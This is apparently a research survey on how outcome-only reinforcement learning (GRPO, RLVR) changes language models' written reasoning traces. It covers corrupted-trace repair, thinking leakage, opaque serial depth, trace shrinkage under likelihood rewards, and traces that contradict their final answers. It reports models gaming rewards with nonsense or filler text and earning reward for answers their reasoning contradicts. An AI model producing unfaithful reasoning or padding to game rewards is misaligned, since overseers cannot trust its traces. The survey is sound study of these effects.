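Wen and colleagues also tested the quality of the traces without relying on a judge. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate traces from different stages of RLVR. Copies trained on later traces did better on AIME, and those trained on the final model's traces nearly matched that model's first-attempt accuracy.

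Even the traces that the judge had marked as incorrect became better teaching material as training went on. A trace with one error may still contain a good plan and many valid steps, so a single verdict of right or wrong does not capture some of the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that the later traces contained something useful, but it does not establish that the model that wrote them needed them for its own answers.

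The choice of training questions matters too. In an experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to find the value of a variable in a system of equations. Training only on the hardest problems gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty, while training on an even mix of easy and hard ones gave 96.2%. The paper's theoretical results, which cover a task that requires written steps, support the view that rewarding right answers also strengthens right reasoning.

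On a simpler version of the task, a judge model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model as tracing the chain of equations back from the target and then calculating forward, step by step. The reward had covered only the answer and its format, but the model still learned a sound procedure, probably because no easy alternative gave the right answer.

### Starting from corrupted reasoning

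If rewarding answers strengthens reasoning, GRPO might repair a model that has learned to reason badly. Misra, Vinod and Dai tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), using OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They damaged the example solutions, used SFT to make the model imitate them, and then trained it with GRPO on the undamaged problems and answers.

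They based the damage on six kinds of mistake they had seen the model make, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program inserted a mistake into either the first or the last equation of a solution and carried the wrong number to the end. Some examples had a wrong trace and a wrong answer, some a wrong trace and the right answer, and some a correct trace and a wrong answer. The share of damaged examples ranged from 10% to 100%. Including one undamaged version for comparison, there were 361 starting models.

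Their main measure was the share of test problems that a model solved in at least one of two attempts.

| Examples used for SFT | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 35.00% |
| Undamaged solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| All solutions damaged (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight short examples with wrong sums | not reported here | 69.30% |

The three-line examples in the last row were as simple as "655 + 115 = 26", followed by the answer 26. The model learned from them how to lay out a response, but not how to do arithmetic correctly. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns the form of a solution during SFT and finds reasoning that works during GRPO.

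The models that had imitated damaged solutions all recovered to a similar level after GRPO. After SFT alone, the worst of the 361 models scored 43.57 percentage points below the one that had imitated undamaged solutions, but after GRPO the largest shortfall was 1.83 points. SFT did the most damage when a correct trace came with a wrong answer, and GRPO repaired those models too, probably because the easiest way for them to improve was to start giving the answers that their traces supported.

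Some of the other findings are less certain. Eight short examples with correct sums led to a score of 60.93%, more than eight points below the result for wrong sums. There is no obvious reason why wrong sums should work better, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance. Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO, which is unsurprising because the scores after GRPO hardly varied.

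Despite the paper's title, Misra and colleagues graded only final answers, not the traces that the models wrote after GRPO. The most informative traces to grade would be those from the models that had imitated wrong traces with right answers. These models might have learned to reason correctly, or they might have kept writing wrong traces while getting better at answering. The first explanation is more likely because small models usually need written steps for problems like these, but accuracy alone cannot show which is correct.

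### Thinking leakage

GRPO can also bring out reasoning habits that a model already has. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models write long deliberations before answering. In no-think mode, the prompt contains an empty thinking section and the model goes straight to its solution, which can still include working. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three of these models in no-think mode and rewarded only the final answer.

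They tested the models on 90 AIME problems, still in no-think mode. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became ten times as common. For comparison, the original model scored 74% in thinking mode.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much a response resembled thinking by using the original model to calculate how likely the text was in thinking mode and in no-think mode. They counted a response as more think-like if its text was more likely in thinking mode relative to no-think mode. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses were more think-like than the original no-think responses in 94% of comparisons, compared with 86% and 84% for the two smaller models.

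The model's internal activity changed in the same way. Zhu and colleagues identified a small set of directions in that activity that distinguished the two modes, and reset only this part of the trained model to its original values. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, which removed 75% of the gain from training. Resetting an equally large random part had almost no effect. The percentages are uncertain because there were only two responses per problem, but the difference is large.

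They then looked for the cause in the GRPO signal. They had the original model answer 256 training questions 20 times each and divided the responses into groups of five. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the right ones were more think-like by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on how many were right. A single update based on the real advantages moved the model towards thinking mode. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, the update moved the model slightly the other way.

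This is the same mechanism as in the theorem, with "think-like" in place of "correct". A small difference in success rates was enough to favour a style of reasoning that training did not reward directly. But a think-like response can still contain errors, and Zhu and colleagues did not grade the reasoning. The models had also learned to deliberate before this training began, so the result may not extend to models without a thinking mode.

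The experiment also leaves open whether the longer responses caused the gain in accuracy. Resetting the internal activity shortened the responses from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200, but it also affected the model directly while it was writing the answer, and either change could have reduced accuracy. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues pushed the original model partway towards thinking mode, until it used about as many reflective words as the trained model. It scored only 29%, so those words alone do not explain the improvement.

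## The view that reasoning is used only where the task requires it

On a third view, the same outcome-only reward can lead a model to use its traces on tasks it can't answer without them and ignore them on other tasks. When the model needs its traces, right answers mostly follow from good ones, so training strengthens those, but the reasoning can drift on tasks where the model doesn't need it. The arguments for drift and for improvement would then both be correct, but for different tasks.

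### Why some answers need written steps

A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another. Squaring a number, then squaring the result, and so on a thousand times takes more dependent operations than a few dozen layers can perform, unless the model has learned a shortcut. Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit because later passes can take them as input to the first layer.

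*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a version of this view for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems where nearly all the work can be done in parallel. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

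Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified the limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* using opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can perform without passing through a readable step, such as a written token. They calculated that it is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. These operations are tiny (adding four numbers counts as two), so the totals correspond to far fewer steps of reasoning. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the smallest model's total.

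Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that this depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, mostly in line with the number of layers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The argument would be much weaker for designs that pass internal states from one token to the next without turning them into text.

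Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested which ordinary questions exceed the limit by giving three chat models the same questions with and without a reasoning trace. On most benchmarks, responses without traces were limited to 32 or 64 tokens. Traces raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks, but by less than 5 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. As problems required more steps, accuracy fell without traces but stayed roughly level with them.

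Written steps may also help for a statistical reason. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as a choice among N possible answers. They estimate that the error of a direct answer grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. If the model instead makes n smaller choices among m options each, with mⁿ = N, the errors add up to:

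n × m^(2/d)

Suppose d is 4. With 10,000 possible answers, the direct error is proportional to 100, but four steps with ten options each reduce this to about 12.6. With four possible answers, the direct error is proportional to 2, and two steps with two options each raise this to 2.8. Steps therefore lower the error when there are many possible answers but raise it when there are few. The formulas give bounds rather than exact error rates, and they assume that the training data covers every step equally well.

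### Training the same model with and without a trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether traces help during training. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, and 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. For each task, they trained one copy of the model to write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. They trained another to answer immediately by placing the answer's opening tag right after the question. Both copies trained with GRPO on 20,000 examples, with otherwise identical settings.

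They then grouped the tasks by the finished reasoning model's scores on CIR and Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which measures whether another model reaches the same answer from the trace with and without the question. On tasks where both scores were below 0.15, training to reason lowered final accuracy by an average of 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other tasks, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 compared with training to answer directly.

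Truncating the trace at test time can't show whether it was useful during training. Even if the answer stays the same, the trace may have helped earlier, for instance by leading the model to right answers that training then reinforced. If the answer changes, the cause may just be the unfamiliar format, as it may have been when the loan model had to answer at once. The direct-answer copy had no trace to learn from and was trained in the direct-answer format throughout. If it does as well as the reasoning copy, the trace was not necessary for learning the task. If the reasoning copy does better, the trace helped at some point, but this doesn't show that the finished model still needs it.

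Reasoning may still help on tasks where CIR and SR are low. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks with both scores near zero, including small sudoku puzzles and matrix rotations, on which ordinary training levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.3. When they first trained the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, its accuracy after reinforcement learning reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of examples. The original traces probably contributed little to the answers because the model could not write useful ones. After ordinary training, a typical trace for futoshiki, a number puzzle, contained only a statement that the player needed to solve it.

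This kind of comparison works only if the direct-answer model answers directly. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models in no-think mode, but the models went back to long deliberation on competition problems. When the team tripled the weight changes that training had made to the largest model, 51% of its responses contained the marker that closes a thinking section, although the prompt had already closed it. Their result also supports the third view, because an outcome-only reward brought written deliberation back on problems where it helped.

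Written reasoning seems less useful for recognizing images. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to classify without explicit thinking can outperform those trained to think first, especially when the models are small.

### Corrupted steps on easy and hard questions

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) asked whether models follow their traces more closely on harder questions, with difficulty defined by the model's own accuracy. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps and corrupted one step, for example by changing "5 + 3 = 8" apples to "5 + 7 = 12". They deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or ignore it and still answer correctly.

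Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google, had a normal accuracy of 86.5% on GSM8K and gave a wrong answer after 3.9% of the corruptions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, its normal accuracy was 74.8%, and it gave a wrong answer after 22.3% of the corruptions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, its normal accuracy was 57.9%, and it gave a wrong answer after 40.9% of the corruptions.

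Jia and Mu had changed numbers or operations on GSM8K but inserted false claims on the other benchmarks, so these comparisons mixed two kinds of corruption. They ran further tests that varied the corruption and the difficulty separately. False claims on GSM8K led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time. The kind of corruption still mattered, since false claims misled the model on only 18.6% of attempts at those arithmetic problems.

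Their cleanest evidence comes from within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of corruption stayed the same. Error rates there ranged across subjects from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The BIG-Bench Hard rate is probably too high, because automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample that two people checked, the rate was 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K, the same order as under automatic scoring.

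But a model may follow a corrupted step even on a task that does not require written reasoning. Questions about global facts, for example, mostly require recall, and a model whose recall of a fact is uncertain may base its answer on a false claim that is stated confidently. Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested by Kurtulush and by Jia and Mu, is a clearer example.

| Measure for Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | MMLU |
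|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a trace (Kurtulush) | 13.8% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy with a trace (Kurtulush) | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| Wrong answers after a corrupted step (Jia and Mu) | 12.4% | 62.8% |

Llama could solve few GSM8K problems when Kurtulush removed the whole reasoning trace, but it was seldom misled when Jia and Mu corrupted one step. Jia and Mu let the model keep writing, so it could redo the calculation correctly. On MMLU, the trace hardly improved accuracy, yet a false claim in it often changed the answer. The figures are not strictly comparable because Llama's normal accuracy on both benchmarks was lower in Jia and Mu's experiment. Even so, Jia and Mu's description of traces on easy tasks as decorative goes too far for GSM8K, where the model still needed to write out its working.

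Jia and Mu did not compare models before and after training, but they tested a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. They treat it as an exception because corrupted steps misled it less often on MMLU (2.7%) than on GSM8K (5.1%). However, its accuracy was higher on MMLU, so MMLU was the easier task by their own definition, and the result fits their prediction. The model does differ from others in how rarely it followed errors. On BIG-Bench Hard, corrupted steps misled it 16.8% of the time at an accuracy of 20.2%, compared with 65.5% for Llama at 40.1%. A model's training therefore seems to matter as well as how hard it finds the task.

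### When a trace stops being needed

A question that one model needs a trace to answer may not require one from another model. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how early in a trace a model's final answer can be predicted. One method interrupted the trace and forced an answer, and the other used small trained classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. With DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both methods often predicted answers to MMLU questions from the start of the trace, well before the text revealed them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prediction accuracy began near chance and improved as the trace went on. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, MMLU answers were generally predictable earlier in larger models.

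Training also changes how well a model answers without a reasoning trace. If early in training a model is right 60% of the time with a trace and 10% without one, and later it is right 92% of the time with a trace and 90% without one, the trace's contribution to average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn to answer without the steps it was first trained to write. They trained small transformers to work through tasks in writing, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. One task was parity, which means determining whether a hidden set of positions in a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They proved that a simplified transformer first learns to compute parity step by step and then learns to give the answer directly, although learning to do so from scratch is computationally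 hard.

They also ran experiments on tasks of up to 25 steps. Widening the models helped them internalize the steps more than adding layers did, which suggests that the models found parallel shortcuts instead of carrying out each step in turn. A long trace can therefore overstate how much sequential computation a task needs. But as the written steps disappeared, accuracy fell on inputs unlike the training data, so a trace that contributes nothing on familiar questions may still be useful on unfamiliar ones.

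This training used example traces and a schedule that deliberately removed them, so it does not show that outcome-only rewards have the same effect. Yu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show this either, because it reports final accuracy and does not track when the trace helped. A better test would be to save one model at several points in training and compare its accuracy with and without a trace at each point.

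### What "required" can mean

The third view becomes circular if "required" means only that cutting the trace changes the answer, because needing the trace and depending on it are then the same thing. Better measures of need are the model's accuracy without a trace and the accuracy of a model trained to answer directly. Yu and colleagues avoid this circularity by comparing scores for a model's traces with the performance of a separate model that never wrote any. Jia and Mu's measure of difficulty is also independent of their corruption test, but a question can be hard because the model lacks a fact, which written reasoning may not supply.

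The view can be tested if there is an independent measure of whether a task requires reasoning, and as a strict rule it is false. The loan model needed no intermediate steps to apply its rule, but its recommendations still mostly followed its traces. On Yu and colleagues' eight puzzle tasks, the model didn't use its traces, even though better reasoning would have helped.

Training on a task can fail to teach a model to reason even when the task is impossible without written steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves this for its chain-following task, where learning becomes infeasible if the training data contain too few simple examples.

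## Does the written reasoning shrink or disappear?

If a model earns as much reward without a reasoning trace as with one, training may lead it to write less and less reasoning before it answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Meta saw this happen when the reference answers were long, but not when they were short.

They trained two 3-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain about 7,000 and 39,000 mathematics problems with short answers. NuminaProof contains about 50,000 theorems with full proofs as reference answers, and Alpaca contains about 50,000 general instructions, mostly with long answers. They compared several likelihood rewards and, for the short answers, an exact-match reward. As a baseline, they used SFT to train models to give the reference answer without a reasoning trace.

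### Long answers and short ones

On proofs, the log-probability reward cut Llama's average trace from 474 tokens to 9 and Qwen's from 226 to 5. These counts include 5 tokens for the tags around the reasoning, so Qwen wrote almost nothing between the tags.

The table gives average trace lengths in tokens, with perplexity in parentheses. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the reference answer. At a perplexity of 3, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step.

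| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474 (3.62) | 226 (3.27) | 134 (3.85) | 84 (4.04) |
| Log-probability | 9 (3.04) | 5 (2.77) | 14 (2.56) | 17 (2.44) |
| Mean per-token probability | 9 (3.05) | 10 (2.78) | 9 (2.59) | 15 (2.46) |
| Probability | 470 (3.62) | 225 (3.27) | 59 (4.84) | 17 (3.66) |
| SFT without a trace | 5 (3.04) | 5 (2.77) | 5 (2.56) | 5 (2.44) |

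With log-probability rewards, the models predicted the reference answers only as well as the SFT models did. Plain probability rewards barely changed the traces on proofs, but only because the models learned almost nothing. On Alpaca, they shortened the traces too, and Llama's predictions got worse. Mean per-token probability rewards also led to very short traces on both datasets, so the logarithm can't be the only cause.

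Perplexity measures how well the model predicts one reference text, and nobody graded the proofs that the models wrote themselves. A model can predict a given proof well and still be poor at finding one, so traces might have improved correctness in a way this experiment did not measure.

On math problems with short answers, the log-probability reward shortened the reasoning traces early in training, but their length later recovered. The exact-match and plain-probability rewards did not cause this dip.

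| Model and dataset | Trace before training | Trace after log-probability | Trace after exact match | Accuracy, log-probability | Accuracy, SFT without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 299 | 321 | 43.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 381 | 452 | 56.8% | 18.3% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 355 | 437 | 295 | 32.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 218 | 533 | 454 | 37.9% | 11.5% |

The traces may have come back because the models got few of these problems right without them (last column), so a model that stopped writing them would have lost a lot of reward. This fits the view that models keep their reasoning where the task requires it.

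The two sets of runs also differed in other ways. Short-answer runs usually had 32 traces per question and a mild penalty for drifting from the original model, while long-answer runs had four traces and the main ones had no such penalty. The number of traces is probably not the cause, because short-answer runs with four traces per question still ended with averages of 284 to 430 tokens under log-probability.

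### How the answer can improve without the trace

The mathematics of the log-probability reward shows how a model can make progress while its trace disappears. Training tries to raise the average reward J over the traces that the model might write:

J = Σ P(z ∣ q) × log P(a* ∣ q, z)

The sum runs over all possible traces z. The symbol ∇ (the gradient) stands for the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Both factors depend on those parameters, so the product rule gives two sums:

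∇J = Σ ∇P(z ∣ q) × log P(a* ∣ q, z) + Σ P(z ∣ q) × ∇log P(a* ∣ q, z)

Because ∇P equals P × ∇log P, both sums are averages over the model's own traces:

∇J = average of [ log P(a* ∣ q, z) × ∇log P(z ∣ q) + ∇log P(a* ∣ q, z) ]

The part with ∇log P(z ∣ q) is ordinary reinforcement learning on the trace. In practice, it compares traces for the same question, as GRPO does, and favours those after which the reference answer is more probable. The part with ∇log P(a* ∣ q, z) trains the model to give the reference answer after any trace, good or bad, which is why it worried Zhou and colleagues. If the trace is empty, only this second part remains, and as Tang and colleagues point out, it is then identical to SFT.

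Suppose the reward is the log-probability of a reference proof, and a model is equally likely to write a page of reasoning or nothing. The log-probability is −130 after the page and −125 after nothing, so the trace part of the update favours writing nothing. The answer part raises both values, perhaps to −120 and −115. The average reward has then risen by 10, but the reasoning contributed nothing to the gain and still scores 5 points worse than an empty trace. As empty traces become more common, more of the answer training happens after them, which could widen the gap.

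The answer part trains only the answer's tokens, so it does not itself teach the model to skip its reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning can teach this directly. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning reasoning models on examples without reasoning traces can quickly remove their explicit reasoning, and that leaving selected tokens out of the training loss largely preserved it.

When the reward is plain probability, the same derivation gives both parts an extra factor of P(a* ∣ q, z). This probability is tiny for a whole proof, which explains why the traces in the proof experiment stayed long but unchanged.

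### Why shorter traces earned more

Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause in the original Llama model. They had it write 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems per dataset and measured how trace length correlated with the log-probability of the reference answer. Among traces for the same question, longer ones tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability, both on proofs and on MATH. When they pooled the traces for all the proofs, the correlation became slightly positive, because pooling mixes differences between questions with differences between traces. The negative correlation is the relevant one for training, because the algorithm compares only traces for the same question.

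On MATH, the within-question correlation was slightly positive with plain probability, which fits the lack of a dip under that reward. The original model also predicted reference answers better directly after the question than after its own trace. These measurements explain why log-probability training shortened traces at first, but not why traces grew longer again on MATH and stayed short on proofs.

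The team considered two explanations for that difference. One is credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many choices led to a reward. A long trace contains more choices, so a model may need more training to learn which long traces help. Length would then fall at first and recover later, as it did on MATH. But this explanation does not account for the lack of a dip under plain probability, and it implies that forcing traces to stay long should have helped.

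The other is that a model may reason internally while it writes a long answer. It makes several hundred passes through its layers to write a proof of several hundred tokens, but very few to write an answer such as "19". Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length. A simpler possibility is that the earlier lines of the reference proof serve as a trace, since they are already in the model's input when training scores a late line.

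A similar problem occurs in variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data into a hidden variable and reconstruct the data from it. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) describes how a network that predicts each token from the previous ones can reconstruct text well without using the hidden variable. The parallel with long answers is only partial, because autoencoder training penalizes the hidden variable for carrying information and trace training has no such penalty.

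### Keeping the traces long by force

Kwiatkowski and colleagues then tried to stop the traces on long answers from shrinking. They added a length penalty to the reward:

r × min(trace length − L, 0)

The length penalty is r for each token by which a trace falls short of L. Values of L ranged from 100 to 500, and r was set so that the penalty would roughly cancel what the model had gained by shortening its traces in the first 40 steps. Other runs used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. Both methods kept the traces longer, but the models then predicted the reference answers less well.

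They also tried a warm start, in case the original model was unused to answering after a trace. They collected traces from Llama and used SFT to train it to produce the reference proof after each one, without training it on the traces. When reinforcement learning began from this model, traces settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, so part of the shrinkage seems to have occurred because the original model was unused to this format. The longer traces still did not measurably help, since perplexity stayed close to that of SFT.

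### Longer training on proofs

Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs. Their method, JEPO, averages the reference answer's probability across a group of traces and uses the logarithm of that average as the group's score. Suppose a proof has log-probabilities of −120, −125, −125 and −125 after four traces. These average −123.75, but the logarithm of the average probability is about −121.4. One good trace can lift the group's score, so a model loses less when it generates traces that don't help.

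They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the Numina collection. At both sizes, models trained with JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than models trained with SFT after the same number of passes through the data, and they were still better when progress levelled off. Each pass took more compute with JEPO because the model wrote four traces for every proof.

In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, JEPO left traces of only 34 tokens for Llama and 14 for Qwen on proofs, and it only matched SFT. They attribute the difference from the results of Tang and colleagues, who trained about ten times as long, to the amount of training. But Tang and colleagues also used batches of 64 or 128 questions instead of 8, a learning rate 25 times lower, larger models, and a mild penalty for drift, any of which could have contributed.

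When Tang and colleagues removed the answer part of JEPO's update, the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off at a worse result on proofs. On MATH, however, giving that part little weight worked better, because at full weight it encouraged the model to memorize answers regardless of the trace. The researchers suggest that a trace for a short problem nearly states the answer, whereas a trace for a proof is more like an outline that leaves much of the work undone.

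JEPO's advantage over SFT is evidence that reinforcement learning on long answers can outperform SFT. It is weaker evidence about the traces, because Tang and colleagues compared likelihoods, not trace lengths. They also note that training the model to predict the answer after many different traces adds variety, which could have improved the predictions even if the content of the traces mattered little.

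### Shrinking under exact match

Traces can also shrink when the reward is a simple check of the answer. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Netflix data to train models to apply yes-or-no guidelines, such as whether a user's query is sensitive. The reward depended only on agreement with a human label. With GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's responses fell from about 300 tokens to 170 on one task and from about 280 to 150 on another. Both drops are a little under half, although Dong and colleagues describe them as a collapse towards zero.

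They argue that the model learned to guess the label because guessing earned as much reward as reasoning. This is likely with yes-or-no questions, since Nadgir and colleagues' formulas suggest that written steps help least when there are few possible answers. But the model's score on the query task, which averages performance on the "yes" and "no" cases, dropped from 0.805 to 0.749. If guessing had worked as well as reasoning, the score should have held steady. It may have dropped because the reward counted all correct labels equally, so the model could gain by favouring the more common one. Mistral-7B, trained in the same way, improved on all four tasks, so the starting model matters too.

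Dong and colleagues tried three ways to lengthen the responses on the query task:

- A bonus for every token led the model to write nonsense up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, and the score fell to 0.210.
- A penalty for missing a target length, with the same formula as Kwiatkowski and colleagues' penalty, produced about 990 tokens of coherent filler and a score of 0.760.
- A bonus for length that the model received only when its answer was correct led to about 980 tokens and a score of 0.851.

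The filler shows that length is an unreliable measure of reasoning. The better score in the last case suggests that longer responses can help on this task, though the model also had a direct incentive to write them.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), standard GRPO shortened the average response to almost nothing on audio questions. Adding a reward for the reasoning steps prevented this.

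A model that learns to skip reasoning can also skip it on problems that need it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on a single question, chosen because answers without reasoning earned a high reward. Average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 training steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 65.0% to 48.4%, so the model had stopped writing out reasoning that it still needed. The question was a deliberately harmful example, and a normal training set would contain many questions where skipping the reasoning lowers the reward.

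Outcome-only rewards often preserve or lengthen the written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning traces, for example, grew longer during training. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on programming still wrote about 5,300 tokens per response after 100 steps. Models rewarded for their own certainty, with no reference answer, shortened their responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049.

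Response length can change for reasons unrelated to whether a question needs reasoning. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning lengthened responses even to questions the model always answered correctly. GRPO gets no training signal from such questions, so the change must have come from training on other questions.

The averaging rule in GRPO can also affect response length. It divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a correct 100-token response gets ten times the weight of one in a correct 1,000-token response. As *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, this favours short correct responses and long incorrect ones. The two effects largely balance in GRPO, but in GSPO, a variant that works on whole responses instead of single tokens, correct responses dominate the updates and lengths tend to fall. When Dong and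 colleagues removed this averaging from GRPO, Qwen's score on the query task still fell, to 0.758, so the averaging rule cannot be the only cause of the drop.

### When the answer is already in view

The incentive to skip reasoning is strongest when the model can copy the answer. *Thinker* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) splits work on a mathematics problem into four stages. The model gives a quick answer, checks it, tries again at greater length if the quick answer was wrong, and then summarizes the successful solution. At the summary stage, the correct answer is already in the model's input.

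The reward for a summary was 1 point if it ended in the same answer, plus 0.001 times the log-probability of the summary as a response to the original question. Chung and colleagues added the second term to discourage bare answers, which a model would be unlikely to give straight after the question. The model still sometimes produced very short summaries, so they gave no reward to any summary under 300 tokens.

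The formula may have been part of the problem, because a reward meant to protect written steps can favour leaving them out. A 400-token summary with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a total of −120 and loses 0.12 points. A bare answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a log-probability of about −6.9 and loses only 0.007 points.

### When long traces earn similar rewards

Very long traces create a different problem for likelihood rewards. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, found that the probability of the reference answer varied less among long traces than among short ones. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write eight responses, each up to 1,536 tokens long, to 128 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 128 from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). As length increased, rewards became more similar both within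 each group of eight and between traces that ended in right and wrong answers.

GRPO keeps updating the model even when rewards are similar, because it divides by their standard deviation. Two traces with rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 get advantages of −1 and +1, just as if the rewards had been 0.20 and 0.80. Differences that may mean little therefore steer training. This could make useful long traces harder to learn, much as in the credit-assignment explanation. It does not by itself push traces to shorten, and Kao and colleagues say that traces tend to grow during training.

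Kao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They split the difference between two traces' log-probability rewards into a part that depends only on the traces' lengths and a remainder specific to each trace. They prove that, under a condition on how predictable the text becomes, the length part is rarely large for long traces of similar length. But they assume that the difference between the remainders vanishes, and for traces of equal length that difference is the whole difference in reward. The explanation therefore depends mostly on this assumption, and they acknowledge that it is an open question when the assumption holds.

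The earlier research behind the assumption concerns deviations per token, which can become small while the total stays large. A deviation of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens changes the log-probability by 10. The measurements support the claim better, but long and short traces often came from different questions, so some of the apparent effect of length may be due to the difficulty of the questions.

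Kao and colleagues' remedy shortens traces on purpose. It penalizes the longer traces in a group, but only if every trace in the group is long and their rewards are close together. It also skips many questions the model is very uncertain about. The method averaged 58.0% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for RLPR, and after 320 steps it had used 62% fewer tokens. Applying the penalty from the start of training instead of after 160 steps cut accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require theorems, from 61.1% to 52.5%. Even with the delay, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. Kao and colleagues suggest that favouring short traces and less uncertain questions may have given the model too little practice on problems that need extended reasoning.

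## Does the reasoning contradict the answer more often as training goes on?

In a GRPO training run on questions about images, Jia and colleagues found that the share of test responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from about 5% to 19%. In their earlier example of such a contradiction, the reasoning derives −11 but the boxed answer is 10, and the response still earns full reward. Two other studies, mostly of video questions, found frequent mismatches after GRPO, but only one compared the same model before and after training. Contradictions seem to be much rarer in text-only mathematics.

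### Contradictions during one training run

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks contain mathematics problems with pictures, and two cover a wider range of subjects. A judge model checked each response in four steps:

1. It identified the conclusion that the trace supported.
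2. It identified the boxed answer and, if this was an option letter, looked up the option's content in the prompt.
3. It compared the two, ignoring differences such as a missing unit or another way of writing the same number.
4. It abstained if the response had no valid answer. Abstentions did not count as contradictions.

Under this procedure, a trace full of mistakes still counts as consistent if its conclusion matches the answer.

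| Share of all test responses | Before training | After 140 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| Trace contradicts answer | 5.0% | 19% |
| Right answer, contradictory trace | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Right answer, consistent trace | 47.3% | 47.4% |

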